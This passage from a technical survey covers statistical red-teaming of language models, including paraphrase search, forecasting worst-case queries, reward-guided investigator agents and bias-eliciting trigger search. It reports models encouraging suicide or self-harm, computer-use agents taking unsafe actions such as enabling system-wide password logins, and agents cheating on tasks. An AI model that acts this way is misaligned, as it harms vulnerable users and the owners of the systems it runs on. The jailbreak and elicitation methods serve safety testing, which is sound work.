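Another model, Grok 3, then wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated rate of harmful answers was $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 0.28, about two million times higher, for the paraphrase "What is the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances?" The best paraphrases of the same request raised the rate from $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.19 on Phi-4 and from $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to 0.45 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the increase somewhat, but plain sampling confirmed that the top paraphrases produced harmful answers much sooner. A couple of dozen rewordings can therefore be enough to find one that makes a very rare behaviour common, at least when the request itself is harmful.

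*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model rather than from a proposal distribution. During generation, it shifts sampling effort towards the partial answers that look most likely to lead to the rare behaviour.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

A tester who has tried 1,000 queries may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 would be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the highest behaviour rates in the small sample, which they call elicitation probabilities. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the rate that only one query in $n$ reaches. Using the statistics of extreme values, they argue that for large $n$

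$$-\ln Q_p(n) \approx C\,n^{-d},$$

and they fit the constants $C$ and $d$ to the ten highest rates.

For example, suppose the top query in 100 has a rate of $10^{-6}$ and the top query in 1,000 has a rate of $10^{-4}$. Then $-\ln Q_p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in $n$, the top query's rate will be 0.2% in 10,000 queries, 1.7% in 100,000 and 6.5% in a million. A few users could therefore regularly see a behaviour that never appeared in testing.

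To test the forecasts, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of a keyword in it, because that takes a single forward pass. They also tested 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set a model up for a job such as health assistant. For these, the behaviour was choosing a misaligned option in a multiple-choice question, for example one that gives the model more power. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten.

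| Forecast | Top-ten extrapolation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with a high keyword probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of the harmful text appearing at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts leading to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

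The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually informative but sometimes very wrong. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

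A fixed text misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones, Tong and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for keywords. The forecasts of whether the highest rate would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

The forecast can help a tester decide how to search for a dangerous query, but it doesn't produce the query. In one experiment, a tester could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and wanted the highest elicitation probability for the money. Using the forecasts, the tester picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the model that was more often the better option would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the choices based on forecasts were right 79% of the time.

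The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which fails if attackers adapt. Jones, Tong and colleagues see optimisation as an alternative, but one that may find inputs too unusual for anyone to send.

Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using their importance-sampling estimates in place of the fixed text. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and did so fairly accurately. They split the requests at random, so paraphrases of the same request could appear in both groups. This makes the test easier than predicting the response to entirely new requests.

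### A reward that rises before the first success

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, built a search around a lower bound on the behaviour rate, the propensity bound or PRBO, in 2025. Suppose a proposal $Q$ writes only answers that show behaviour $c$. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the importance-sampling formula gives

$$\ln P(c \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln Q(y \mid x)\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P).$$

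Suppose the model expresses the behaviour in two wordings, with probabilities of $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and the proposal produces each half the time. The bound is then $8 \times 10^{-7}$, slightly below the true rate of $10^{-6}$. If a new prompt makes both wordings ten times as likely, the bound also rises tenfold. The search can measure this increase from a few answers sampled from the proposal, even though 1,000 answers sampled from the model would probably contain neither wording.

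Raising the bound means reducing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\Vert\, \text{output})$, where the target is the proposal distribution. A search for a higher behaviour rate can therefore be a distribution-level search, similar to Thompson and Sklar's attempt to match an altered copy of the model. The proposal may depend on the prompt, in which case the target changes during the search.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the version for a judge with graded scores. Each answer $y$ from the proposal earns the reward

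$$R = \lambda S(x,y) + \ln P(y \mid x) - \ln Q(y \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ sets its weight. By the same inequality, the average reward is at most $\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[e^{\lambda S}]$. If $S$ is 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, an average reward of $\bar R$ implies a behaviour rate of at least $(e^{\bar R} - 1)/(e^{\lambda} - 1)$.

A later version also draws one answer from the tested model. It takes the larger of $R$ and that answer's $\lambda S$, then subtracts $\ln 2$. The subtraction keeps the result a lower bound, because the average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one. The proposal's answers guide the search while successes are rare, and the model's own answers guide it once successes become common.

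The lower bound can be very loose. If the proposal produces text in a style that is unlikely under the tested model, every token adds to the divergence, and over a long answer the bound may fall many orders of magnitude below the true rate. A low bound therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, though a high one is evidence that it is common, subject to sampling error and the judge's mistakes.

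The bound is the reward for an investigator, a language model that learns by trial and error to write prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) had already reported training investigators to make a chosen behaviour more likely, with a success rate of 100% on a standard set of harmful behaviours and 85% for hallucinations. According to *3b1b Talent*, a careers page from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Transluce trained its agents to write realistic prompts for Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. One finding was that ordinary-seeming prompts could lead models to encourage self-harm.

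### How common are the behaviours, and would anyone write the prompts?

Transluce has since published a much larger collection, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues over 1,300 behaviour patterns in six recent open-weight models, each triggered by a single user message. The team used two search methods. One evolves prompts towards a behaviour using access to the model's internals, and the other generates and tests many prompts.

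Some of the behaviours are dangerous. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged suicide in a user who described how medical bills were draining the family's savings. Nemotron 3 Ultra recommended self-injury to a user who wanted a ritual to seal a promise with a friend. Others are odd, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English ethics question in Russian.

After finding the prompts, the team sampled many new answers to estimate how often each one produced the behaviour. The rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. Even at 1%, a tester who already has the prompt has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 100 answers, so the hard part is finding the prompt.

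Automated searches often exploit gaps in the judge's instructions. Transluce's first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. People therefore reviewed the answers the search found, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers'.

The prompts are readable and mostly plausible, but some of them lean towards the result. The user who wants a ritual asks for something "visceral and physical", and the one with medical bills asks how to give the family "their lives back". A good model should still answer safely, and a distressed person might well write the second message. But the rate for one prompt doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in use, which also depends on how often people write such prompts:

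$$P(c) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

A prompt that triggers the behaviour half the time but makes up only one in a billion messages adds one case per two billion messages. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) partly addresses this by searching for whole categories of user queries that lead to violations. A category can be general enough to come up in real use, while an optimised string may never appear.

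### Treating success as a rate over repeated runs

Once a behaviour is common enough to sample, running each input many times gives a search more information than a single success or failure. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against another copy of GPT-4o. Most attacks had success rates near zero, but a smaller group succeeded much more often.

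They then looked for pairs of attacks with similar wording and very different success rates, showed these pairs to GPT-4o, and asked it to improve the instructions for writing attacks. Of ten suggested additions, they kept the one with the highest average success rate. The new instructions produced more successful attacks than instructions based on pairs whose results differed in a single try.

A single try is a poor label for how often an attack works. Suppose one attack works 60% of the time and a similar one 10%. Trying each once ranks them correctly 54% of the time, ties them 42% of the time and ranks them wrongly 4% of the time. With 50 tries each, the ranking is almost always correct. This takes 19,200 runs instead of 384, and 50 runs are still too few to detect a one-in-a-million behaviour. GPT-4o also acted as the judge, so the gains may not carry over to other models.

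Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and reports an elicitation rate, the share of runs that a judge scores at least 7 out of 10. The results depend heavily on the strength of the search. *BLOOM-WILT* adds a stronger search to Bloom and outperforms the original in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score for the behaviour's presence rose from 51% to 100%. The stronger search also changed which models looked safest.

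### Harmful actions from harmless instructions

Computer-use agents, which operate a computer on a user's behalf, can do damage without writing anything harmful. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for harmless instructions that lead agents to take unsafe actions. In one case, the user wanted an account with limited access to a server, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole system, making it easier to break into.

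The tool AutoElicit starts from an ordinary task in a standard test set. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and a small change to the instruction that makes it more likely, for example leaving a detail unstated. The tool runs the agent, examines what the agent did and revises the instruction, while a set of criteria keeps the wording realistic and harmless. The search found harmful behaviour by Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5% of starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks involving several applications. People checked 117 of the successful instructions, and these also led various other agents to cause harm.

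The 72.5% is the share of starting points from which the search reached a harmful run, not a behaviour rate. A single instruction might cause harm far less often. The results also depend on judging whether the agent acted deliberately. Jones, Zhang and colleagues exclude simple mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, and use the agent's written reasoning to identify deliberate steps. They acknowledge that this reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

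A tester can also compare agents' behaviour rates on fixed scenarios, without searching for inputs. The comparison is fair because every agent faces the same inputs, but an average doesn't show whether the behaviour is concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose a test measures how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 equally weighted scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A tester could then search for small changes to these scenarios that make cheating more frequent, which might change the ranking of the agents, as it did with *BLOOM-WILT*.

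## Can the search expose biases that no single answer shows?

A search for one bad answer can't find a bias when each answer is acceptable on its own. Searches over prompts have found such biases. For example, they have found image prompts about an engineer that never mention gender but produce only men. But the same methods can often skew the model's output in the opposite direction. A skewed result is therefore good evidence of bias only when it comes from an ordinary input, or when changing only the group named in the input changes the output.

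### Harm in one answer and harm in many

Rauh, Mellor and colleagues distinguish instance harm, which a single output causes by itself, from distributional harm, which appears only in aggregate (*Characteristics of Harmful Text*, 2022). A slur is an instance harm. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless by itself, but a model may do distributional harm if it usually makes doctors male when the prompt leaves their gender open. A tester can count slurs and try to reduce them, but usually has to measure distributional harm by comparing a quantity, such as average sentiment, between groups. Of the 17 language-model tests that Rauh and colleagues classify, 13 measure distributional harm. These tests use fixed sets of inputs, so they can miss a bias that appears only with other wording.

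Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 short stories about an engineer, without mentioning gender, and 88 of them have a male lead. One story with a male lead is very weak evidence of bias, because a model that writes male leads 88% of the time is only 1.76 times as likely to produce it as a model that writes them half the time. All 100 stories together practically rule out an even split, because a model that writes male leads half the time would produce 88 or more of them in about one in $10^{15}$ batches.

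For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ stories, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

which gives 80% to 93% here. The interval covers only sampling error. If the judge mislabelled 10% of male leads and 10% of female leads, a measured share of 88% would imply a true share of 97.5%.

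### Trigger phrases and generated groups

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, adapted Wallace and colleagues' token-swapping search to bias. They measured regard, which is how a text would affect most people's view of the person it describes, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They had 302 short texts with known regard, such as "a terrible person". Let $F(r, d)$ be the total log-probability of the texts with regard $r$ when they follow the trigger and an opening that mentions group $d$, such as "The woman was described as". To turn the model against group 1 and in favour of group 2, the search maximised

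$$F(\text{neg}, 1) + F(\text{pos}, 2) - F(\text{pos}, 1) - F(\text{neg}, 2).$$

This objective doesn't specify a target rate, so the search pushes the results for the two groups as far apart as it can. Sheng and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from the smallest GPT-2 for each group and condition. Without a trigger, GPT-2 wrote more negative text about Black people than about White people. A trigger starting with "Ministers UNESCO" widened the gap, and one made mostly of video-game words reversed it. The search also found triggers that shifted bias in either direction for gender and sexual orientation. A different objective, which favoured neutral and positive text about both groups, narrowed the gaps. *ROBBIE* (2023) later used trigger search as a way to reduce bias.

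The test without a trigger is better evidence of the model's own bias. Sheng and colleagues asked the chatbot DialoGPT questions such as "What was Shanice known for?", using 40 names popular among Black Americans and 40 popular among White Americans. Average regard was 0.30 for the Black names and 0.37 for the White names, with 2,000 answers for each. They also split the names at random 100 times, and the resulting gaps had a standard deviation of 0.03. They report a z-score of 22.7 for the racial gap, but 0.07 is only about 2.3 of those standard deviations, so the evidence for a racial gap is moderate. Dividing by the standard error of the mean over the 100 splits gives roughly the reported z-score, but that error is ten times smaller than the standard deviation and would keep shrinking with more splits. With a trigger designed to reduce bias, the averages were 0.53 and 0.52.

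*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to choose the groups, since testers may not think of every group that a chatbot treats badly. The chatbot was based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher generated 10,000 group names from a starting list of 31 legally protected or commonly studied groups. It also generated 100,000 question templates, each with a blank for the group, from 20 offensive questions. A classifier then measured what share of the chatbot's replies about each group were offensive. The groups could be compared directly because the questions differed only in the group named.

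The chatbot spoke favourably about Jainists and Sufi Muslims, and often offensively about white men and "cis white women". Perez and colleagues suspected that the chatbot's written instructions led it to favour minority groups whose values matched those instructions. The generated list of groups also included "Gnomes" and "stupid people", so they recommended using the method only to suggest candidates for people to review. Review is also needed because some groups will look worse by chance. If every group had a true rate of offensive replies of 10% and the tester read 100 replies about each, the worst of 10,000 groups would appear to have a rate of about 23%.

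GPT-2 and Gopher are long out of date, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The designs still apply to newer models.

### Readable prompts for image generators

The closest recent successors search for prompts to image generators. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, have a language model write a prompt $s$ one token at a time and keep the versions that score highest on

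$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid \text{image } i)\right).$$

The first term is the language model's log-probability for the prompt, which keeps the text natural. The second uses classifiers on the generator's internal activations to estimate how often the images show attribute $a$, such as a man. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the bias. The score averages over $K$ images so that one unusual image can't give a prompt a high score.

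Plitsis and colleagues instructed the language model to leave gender and race open. They produced 100 prompts with each method, removed those that revealed the attribute, and generated 10 new images from each of the rest. They tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions of it, one retrained and one that corrects bias as it generates images. The table gives the percentage of images showing the intended gender.

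| Aim and method | Original | Retrained | Corrected while generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, unguided prompts | 69 | 59 | 44 |
| Men, language model told to add subtle bias | 85 | 73 | 46 |
| Men, guided search | 91 | 76 | 67 |
| Women, unguided prompts | 27 | 36 | 56 |
| Women, language model told to add subtle bias | 46 | 41 | 65 |
| Women, guided search | 66 | 42 | 71 |

When the target was women, the search did clearly better on the original model than asking a language model for subtly biased prompts. On the retrained version, its advantage was only 1 to 3 points, within the margin of error, so the two methods worked about equally well. For race, the search raised the share of Black people in the original model's images from 6% to 27%, but its effects on the debiased versions were small and inconsistent.

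Readability matters in these searches because unreadable prompts tend to reveal the gender they are meant to leave open. At least 93% of the prompts from a gradient-based search did so, compared with 10% to 22% from the guided search at this setting. Some such prompts may still be mistaken for evidence of bias. For example, Plitsis and colleagues present a prompt describing "a doctor deeply committed to her patient's well-being" as a discovered bias, although "her" suggests the doctor's gender.

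*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for any kind of bias rather than a chosen one. For each prompt, a language model writes 15 variations that spell out what the prompt leaves open, such as a person's gender or the setting. The search looks for prompts whose images are far from the reference distribution formed by these variations. Each round keeps the five most biased of 15 prompts, rewrites each twice and adds five new ones. One prompt it found made the image generator FLUX.1 Schnell produce only male scientists, and another always produced a dog on grass.

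In a user study, most participants judged the prompt found by the search less biased than a random prompt in only 4 of 40 comparisons. However, the most frequent kind of bias concerned the setting, so many of the discoveries show a lack of variety rather than a social harm. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that writes the variations may also be biased.

Their score also depends more on whether an option appears at all than on how often it appears. It compares each variation with the single most similar image, so one picture of a woman can match every variation that mentions a woman. A set of 14 pictures of men and one of a woman may therefore score almost as well as an even split.

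### Choosing the target shares

None of these searches aims at a set share, but a tester needs a target to compare a share with before calling it biased. The obvious targets are equal shares and real-world shares, and whether the model looks badly or slightly biased depends mainly on which one the tester chooses. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) uses both, and puts the share of women among US software developers at 21%. If the 100 stories had been about US software developers, 88 male leads would be 38 points above an equal share but only 9 points above the workforce share of 79%, which lies just outside the interval of 80% to 93%.

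The size of an equal share depends on how the tester divides people into categories. Jiang and colleagues give each of five racial categories a target of 20%, and merging any two would raise each target to 25%. Real-world shares vary by country and year, and copying them can reinforce existing inequality. Jiang and colleagues think real-world shares suit uses where accurate statistics matter, such as medical diagnosis, and conclude that the choice between equal and real-world shares has to depend on the application.

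A survey could supply the target for opinions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) proposes a "pluralism target", which sets how often each perspective should appear across a model's answers. A developer who took these frequencies from a survey would still have to decide whose opinions to count. A survey target also makes sense only when the model knows nothing relevant about the user. Someone who says they are vegan should get vegan recipes every time, however rare vegans are in the population.

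A tester can avoid choosing a target share by checking for consistency across groups. The tester uses two prompts that differ only in the group named and checks whether some behaviour, such as a negative description, is equally common in the responses to both. A model that insults every group equally often would pass. The test also doesn't apply to the engineer stories, where the group appears only in the output.

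Changing even one word may alter more than the group a text mentions. Rauh and colleagues note that people tend to mention minority traits and leave majority ones unstated, so "the straight man" is less common than "the gay man". Using names to indicate the group sounds more natural, but each name has other associations, so a tester needs many names.

Detecting small differences also requires large samples. If 30% of sampled answers about one group and 20% about another are negative, 100 answers per group give a 95% confidence interval of −2 to 22 percentage points for the difference. With 400 answers per group, the interval is 4 to 16 points.

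### How far are models from a set share?

Jiang and colleagues measured this for four open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They made 100 separate requests for each of 39 occupations in the UK and US, asking the model either to name a gender or to write a story about a day in the worker's life. In some tests, the prompt stated the gender split that the answers should have overall. The table gives the average distance from the target for US occupations, in percentage points.

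| Task and prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B, equal | Qwen 2.5 7B, real-world | Llama 3.1 8B, equal | Llama 3.1 8B, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a gender, no shares stated | 31 | 13 | 36 | 13 |
| Name a gender, shares stated | 41 | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| Write a story, no shares stated | 38 | 26 | 38 | 23 |
| Write a story, shares stated | 35 | 26 | 35 | 30 |

An average distance of 38 points from an equal split corresponds to a split of 88 to 12, as in the engineer example, although the majority may be female in some occupations.

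Plain instructions helped little. When the models named a gender, telling them the target shares made the match worse in 11 of 16 comparisons across the four models, two countries and two targets. Each request was separate, so a model could follow the instruction only by choosing at random in the stated proportions. GPT-4o also failed to do this in Jang and colleagues' test.

Retraining brought the named genders to within 5 to 10 points of an equal split. That is fairly close to the best possible result, since even a perfect 50/50 model would be off by about 4 points on average in 100 draws. But it barely changed the gender shares in stories. Asking a model to name a gender may therefore reveal little about the stories it writes. These models are small and dated, so the figures can't be applied to current commercial models.

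Further training can narrow a model's answers. Kulkarni and colleagues studied a model that spread its solutions over five languages. After training that rewarded only correct answers, it used mostly Chinese in one maths test and mostly Spanish in another.

Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions, with answers that always favoured one side of a divide in cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. With ordinary supervised training, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, which the researchers call default collapse. With more training, the models also became less able to take the other side when told to. They rarely refused, but in most failures they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Training them only to recognise the matching answer restored much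 of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

The multiple-choice measure of default collapse, like greedy decoding, records only which answer gets more probability, so a model that gave the favoured answer 51% probability every time would count as completely collapsed. Free-form answers also shifted towards the favoured side, although instructions to take the other side kept working for longer there. Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided on purpose and don't claim that deployed models behave this way. But their results mean that a tester who uses only neutral prompts can't distinguish a model that merely prefers one view from one that can no longer express the other.

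### When a skewed result is evidence of bias

If a search finds a contrived input that produces 90% men, it shows that the input can steer the model that far, but this doesn't establish a bias. In Plitsis and colleagues' results for engineers, unguided prompts produced 73% men. Searching for prompts that produce men raised this to 84%, and searching for prompts that produce women yielded 68% women. If the 84% proved a bias towards men, the 68% would prove the opposite bias in the same model. Some of the found prompts also hint at the engineer's gender. One describes an engineer serving cake in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl", and showing a woman is a reasonable response to that.

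Sheng and colleagues suggest that the model's bias partly explains why some triggers work better than others, which would make the ease of steering a measure of bias. The image results from Plitsis and colleagues are evidence against this. For all six occupations they tested separately, the search raised the share of women by more percentage points than the share of men, even though unguided prompts produced more men than women for five of the six. This is partly because a share that is already high has less room to rise.

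The 73% is better evidence of a bias towards men, because it comes from ordinary prompts that leave gender open. A search can still help by suggesting ordinary wording that nobody had thought to test. Plitsis and colleagues report that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Nothing in the phrase implies a man, and a user could easily write it. A tester could add the phrase to prompts about other occupations to see whether it raises the share of men there too.

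When the prompt names a group, a search could look for the wording $x$ that maximises the gap between two versions of the same prompt:

$$\left|P(c \mid x, \text{group 1}) - P(c \mid x, \text{group 2})\right|$$

Both versions of the prompt share any strange wording, so a gap that persists in new samples must come from the change of group. But the gap doesn't show which group the model usually treats worse. Sheng and colleagues put the same trigger before prompts about both groups, and different triggers produced gaps in opposite directions. To find the usual direction, the tester has to compare the groups in ordinary wording, as Sheng and colleagues did when they asked DialoGPT about people with different names.

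## When is a match evidence about the model?

When a search reaches its target, the evidence is one input and, usually, a modest number of sampled answers. Those answers may match the target by luck, or because the input contained a request for the behaviour. Testers seldom know which faults a model has, so it is hard to check whether a search method finds them.

### How many answers does a rate need?

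A measured behaviour rate, unlike a next-token probability, is subject to sampling error. To compare two inputs with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Each input then needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 answers per input. Telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200, while telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

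Picking the best of many inputs makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 inputs all lead to some behaviour 10% of the time, and a tester samples each one 20 times. Any given input has only a 0.24% chance of showing the behaviour in 7 or more of its 20 answers, a measured rate of at least 35%. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0024)^{1000} \approx 0.91.$$

The tester would probably report that one input more than triples the rate, although all the inputs are equally good. If the tester then sampled 200 new answers to that input, the measured rate would usually fall between 6% and 14%.

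Resampling only the top-scoring input can miss one with a high true rate. Suppose one of the 1,000 inputs has a true rate of 30%. It scores at least 7 out of 20 only 39% of the time, and on average two or three ordinary inputs also do so by luck. Keeping every input that scores at least 4 out of 20 retains the good one 89% of the time, along with about 133 ordinary ones. Drawing 200 fresh answers for each then separates them easily. This second round takes about 27,000 answers, compared with 20,000 for the first.

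Sampling also inflates a measured divergence. Even if an input matches a target over $k$ categories exactly, the $\mathrm{KL}(\text{output} \,\Vert\, \text{target})$ measured from $n$ answers averages about $(k-1)/(2n)$ nats, which is 0.05 for three categories and 20 answers. Input B from the refuse, hedge and comply example has a true divergence of 0.07 in this direction, so 20 answers can't distinguish it from a perfect match.

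### Testing whether two output distributions differ

Counting works when the tester knows which behaviour to count. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test for any change in meaning. They sample $k$ answers to an original prompt and $k$ to an edited one, turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model, and measure the similarity between pairs of answers. If the edit has no effect, an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the edited one should be about as similar as two answers to the original. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, between the similarities within the original answers and the similarities between original answers and answers to the edited prompt.

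To find out how large the statistic gets by chance, they shuffle all $2k$ answers, split them into two random groups and recompute it. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large}}{1 + B}.$$

Suppose none of 10 original answers comply with a request and 5 of 10 edited answers do. If the edit made no difference, every arrangement of the five compliant answers among the 20 would be equally likely. All five would be in the edited group in 252 of the 15,504 arrangements, a p-value of 1.6%.

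Testing many inputs requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a tester with 1,000 inputs needs a p-value below 0.005% for each. That takes at least 20,000 shuffles per input, but shuffling reuses the same answers, so it needs no further model runs.

Rauba and colleagues put a role instruction, such as "Act as a comedian", before a healthcare question. On GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, but two of the four other roles did. Across all nine models and eight roles, 18 of 72 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. At most two would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 72 tests. Effect sizes should also be compared with a baseline, since roles with no significant effect on GPT-4 still had effect sizes between 0.15 and 0.27, compared with 0.32 for the comedian.

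A significant result shows that the answers changed, but the change may not matter for safety. Rauba and colleagues point out that a non-significant result means only that their similarity measure detected no shift in meaning, so the two distributions may still differ.

A test that finds no difference isn't enough to show a match, because a small enough sample will be consistent with almost any target. Ten compliant answers out of 20 fit a target of 50%, but they also fit any true rate from 30% to 70%. Narrowing that range to 45% to 55% takes about 385 answers.

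### Mistakes by the judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives three reasons why a judge's published accuracy may not apply to red-teaming. Attacks can distort the text a model writes, models differ in style, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge. The paper corrects a measured success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful.

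A judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful, depends on the input. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones. For an input with a true rate of 1%, the measured rate is 2.9% and the precision is only 31%. For an input with a true rate of 30%, the measured rate is 28% and the precision is 95%. Using an average precision would correct both measured rates wrongly, so people should label answers to the winning input.

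If the same judge guides the search and scores the result, the search will favour inputs whose answers the judge misjudges, and the judge will repeat the mistake on fresh samples. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two ways of scoring the best of many answers. In the first, a separate scorer picks the answer and the judge then assesses it. In the second, the judge does both, so an attack succeeds if the judge flags any answer. The second method's success rate can never be lower than the first's. Using a different judge for the final count helps, unless both judges make the same errors.

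### Did the input supply the behaviour?

Suppose a search aims for an even split between "yes" and "no" and finds the prompt "Answer yes or no at random". New samples may confirm the match, but it shows only that the model follows the instruction. A failure would be more informative, such as GPT-4o's inability to draw from a 70/30 split.

An input elicits a behaviour if only a model with the suspected fault would respond to it that way, and supplies the behaviour if a model without the fault would too. The distinction matters less for outputs that are unacceptable in any context. A prompt that extracts working instructions for a weapon shows a failure, however contrived the prompt, unless it already contains the instructions.

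Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect that a searcher with no limit on the prompt will often succeed. They argue that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, a long enough prompt can bring it out. In their framework, the model's distribution over text is a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$, with a small weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

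$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, just as coin flips did for the two-coin predictor. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Now let the prompt consist of sentences drawn from the bad component. If each sentence adds more than $\beta$ nats to the logarithm of these odds on average, the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and the bad component soon dominates. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's average score never exceeds some negative number $\gamma$. They prove that some prompt of

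$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

For example, if the bad component has a weight of one in a million, $\beta$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, four sentences are enough. Safety training that made the component another million times rarer would raise the number needed by less than three. Generating 100 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved answer would raise it by about one.

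Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. They sampled sentences from the copy and gave them to the original as a prompt. The original's output distribution approached the copy's within about three sentences. A standard prompt telling the model to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

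### What the theorem assumes

The theorem does not cover every behaviour with a non-zero probability. It requires a component that stays bad after every prompt. A model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence rude with a probability of 1% has no such component, and no prompt can make it ruder.

The mixture also implies that the model treats everything in the prompt as evidence about which component is writing. A model that disregards suspicious text, or that returns to good behaviour after a lapse, doesn't fit the mixture. Wolf and colleagues present it as one way to model personas and leave the question of how well real models fit it to future work. They also prove that in a conversation the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

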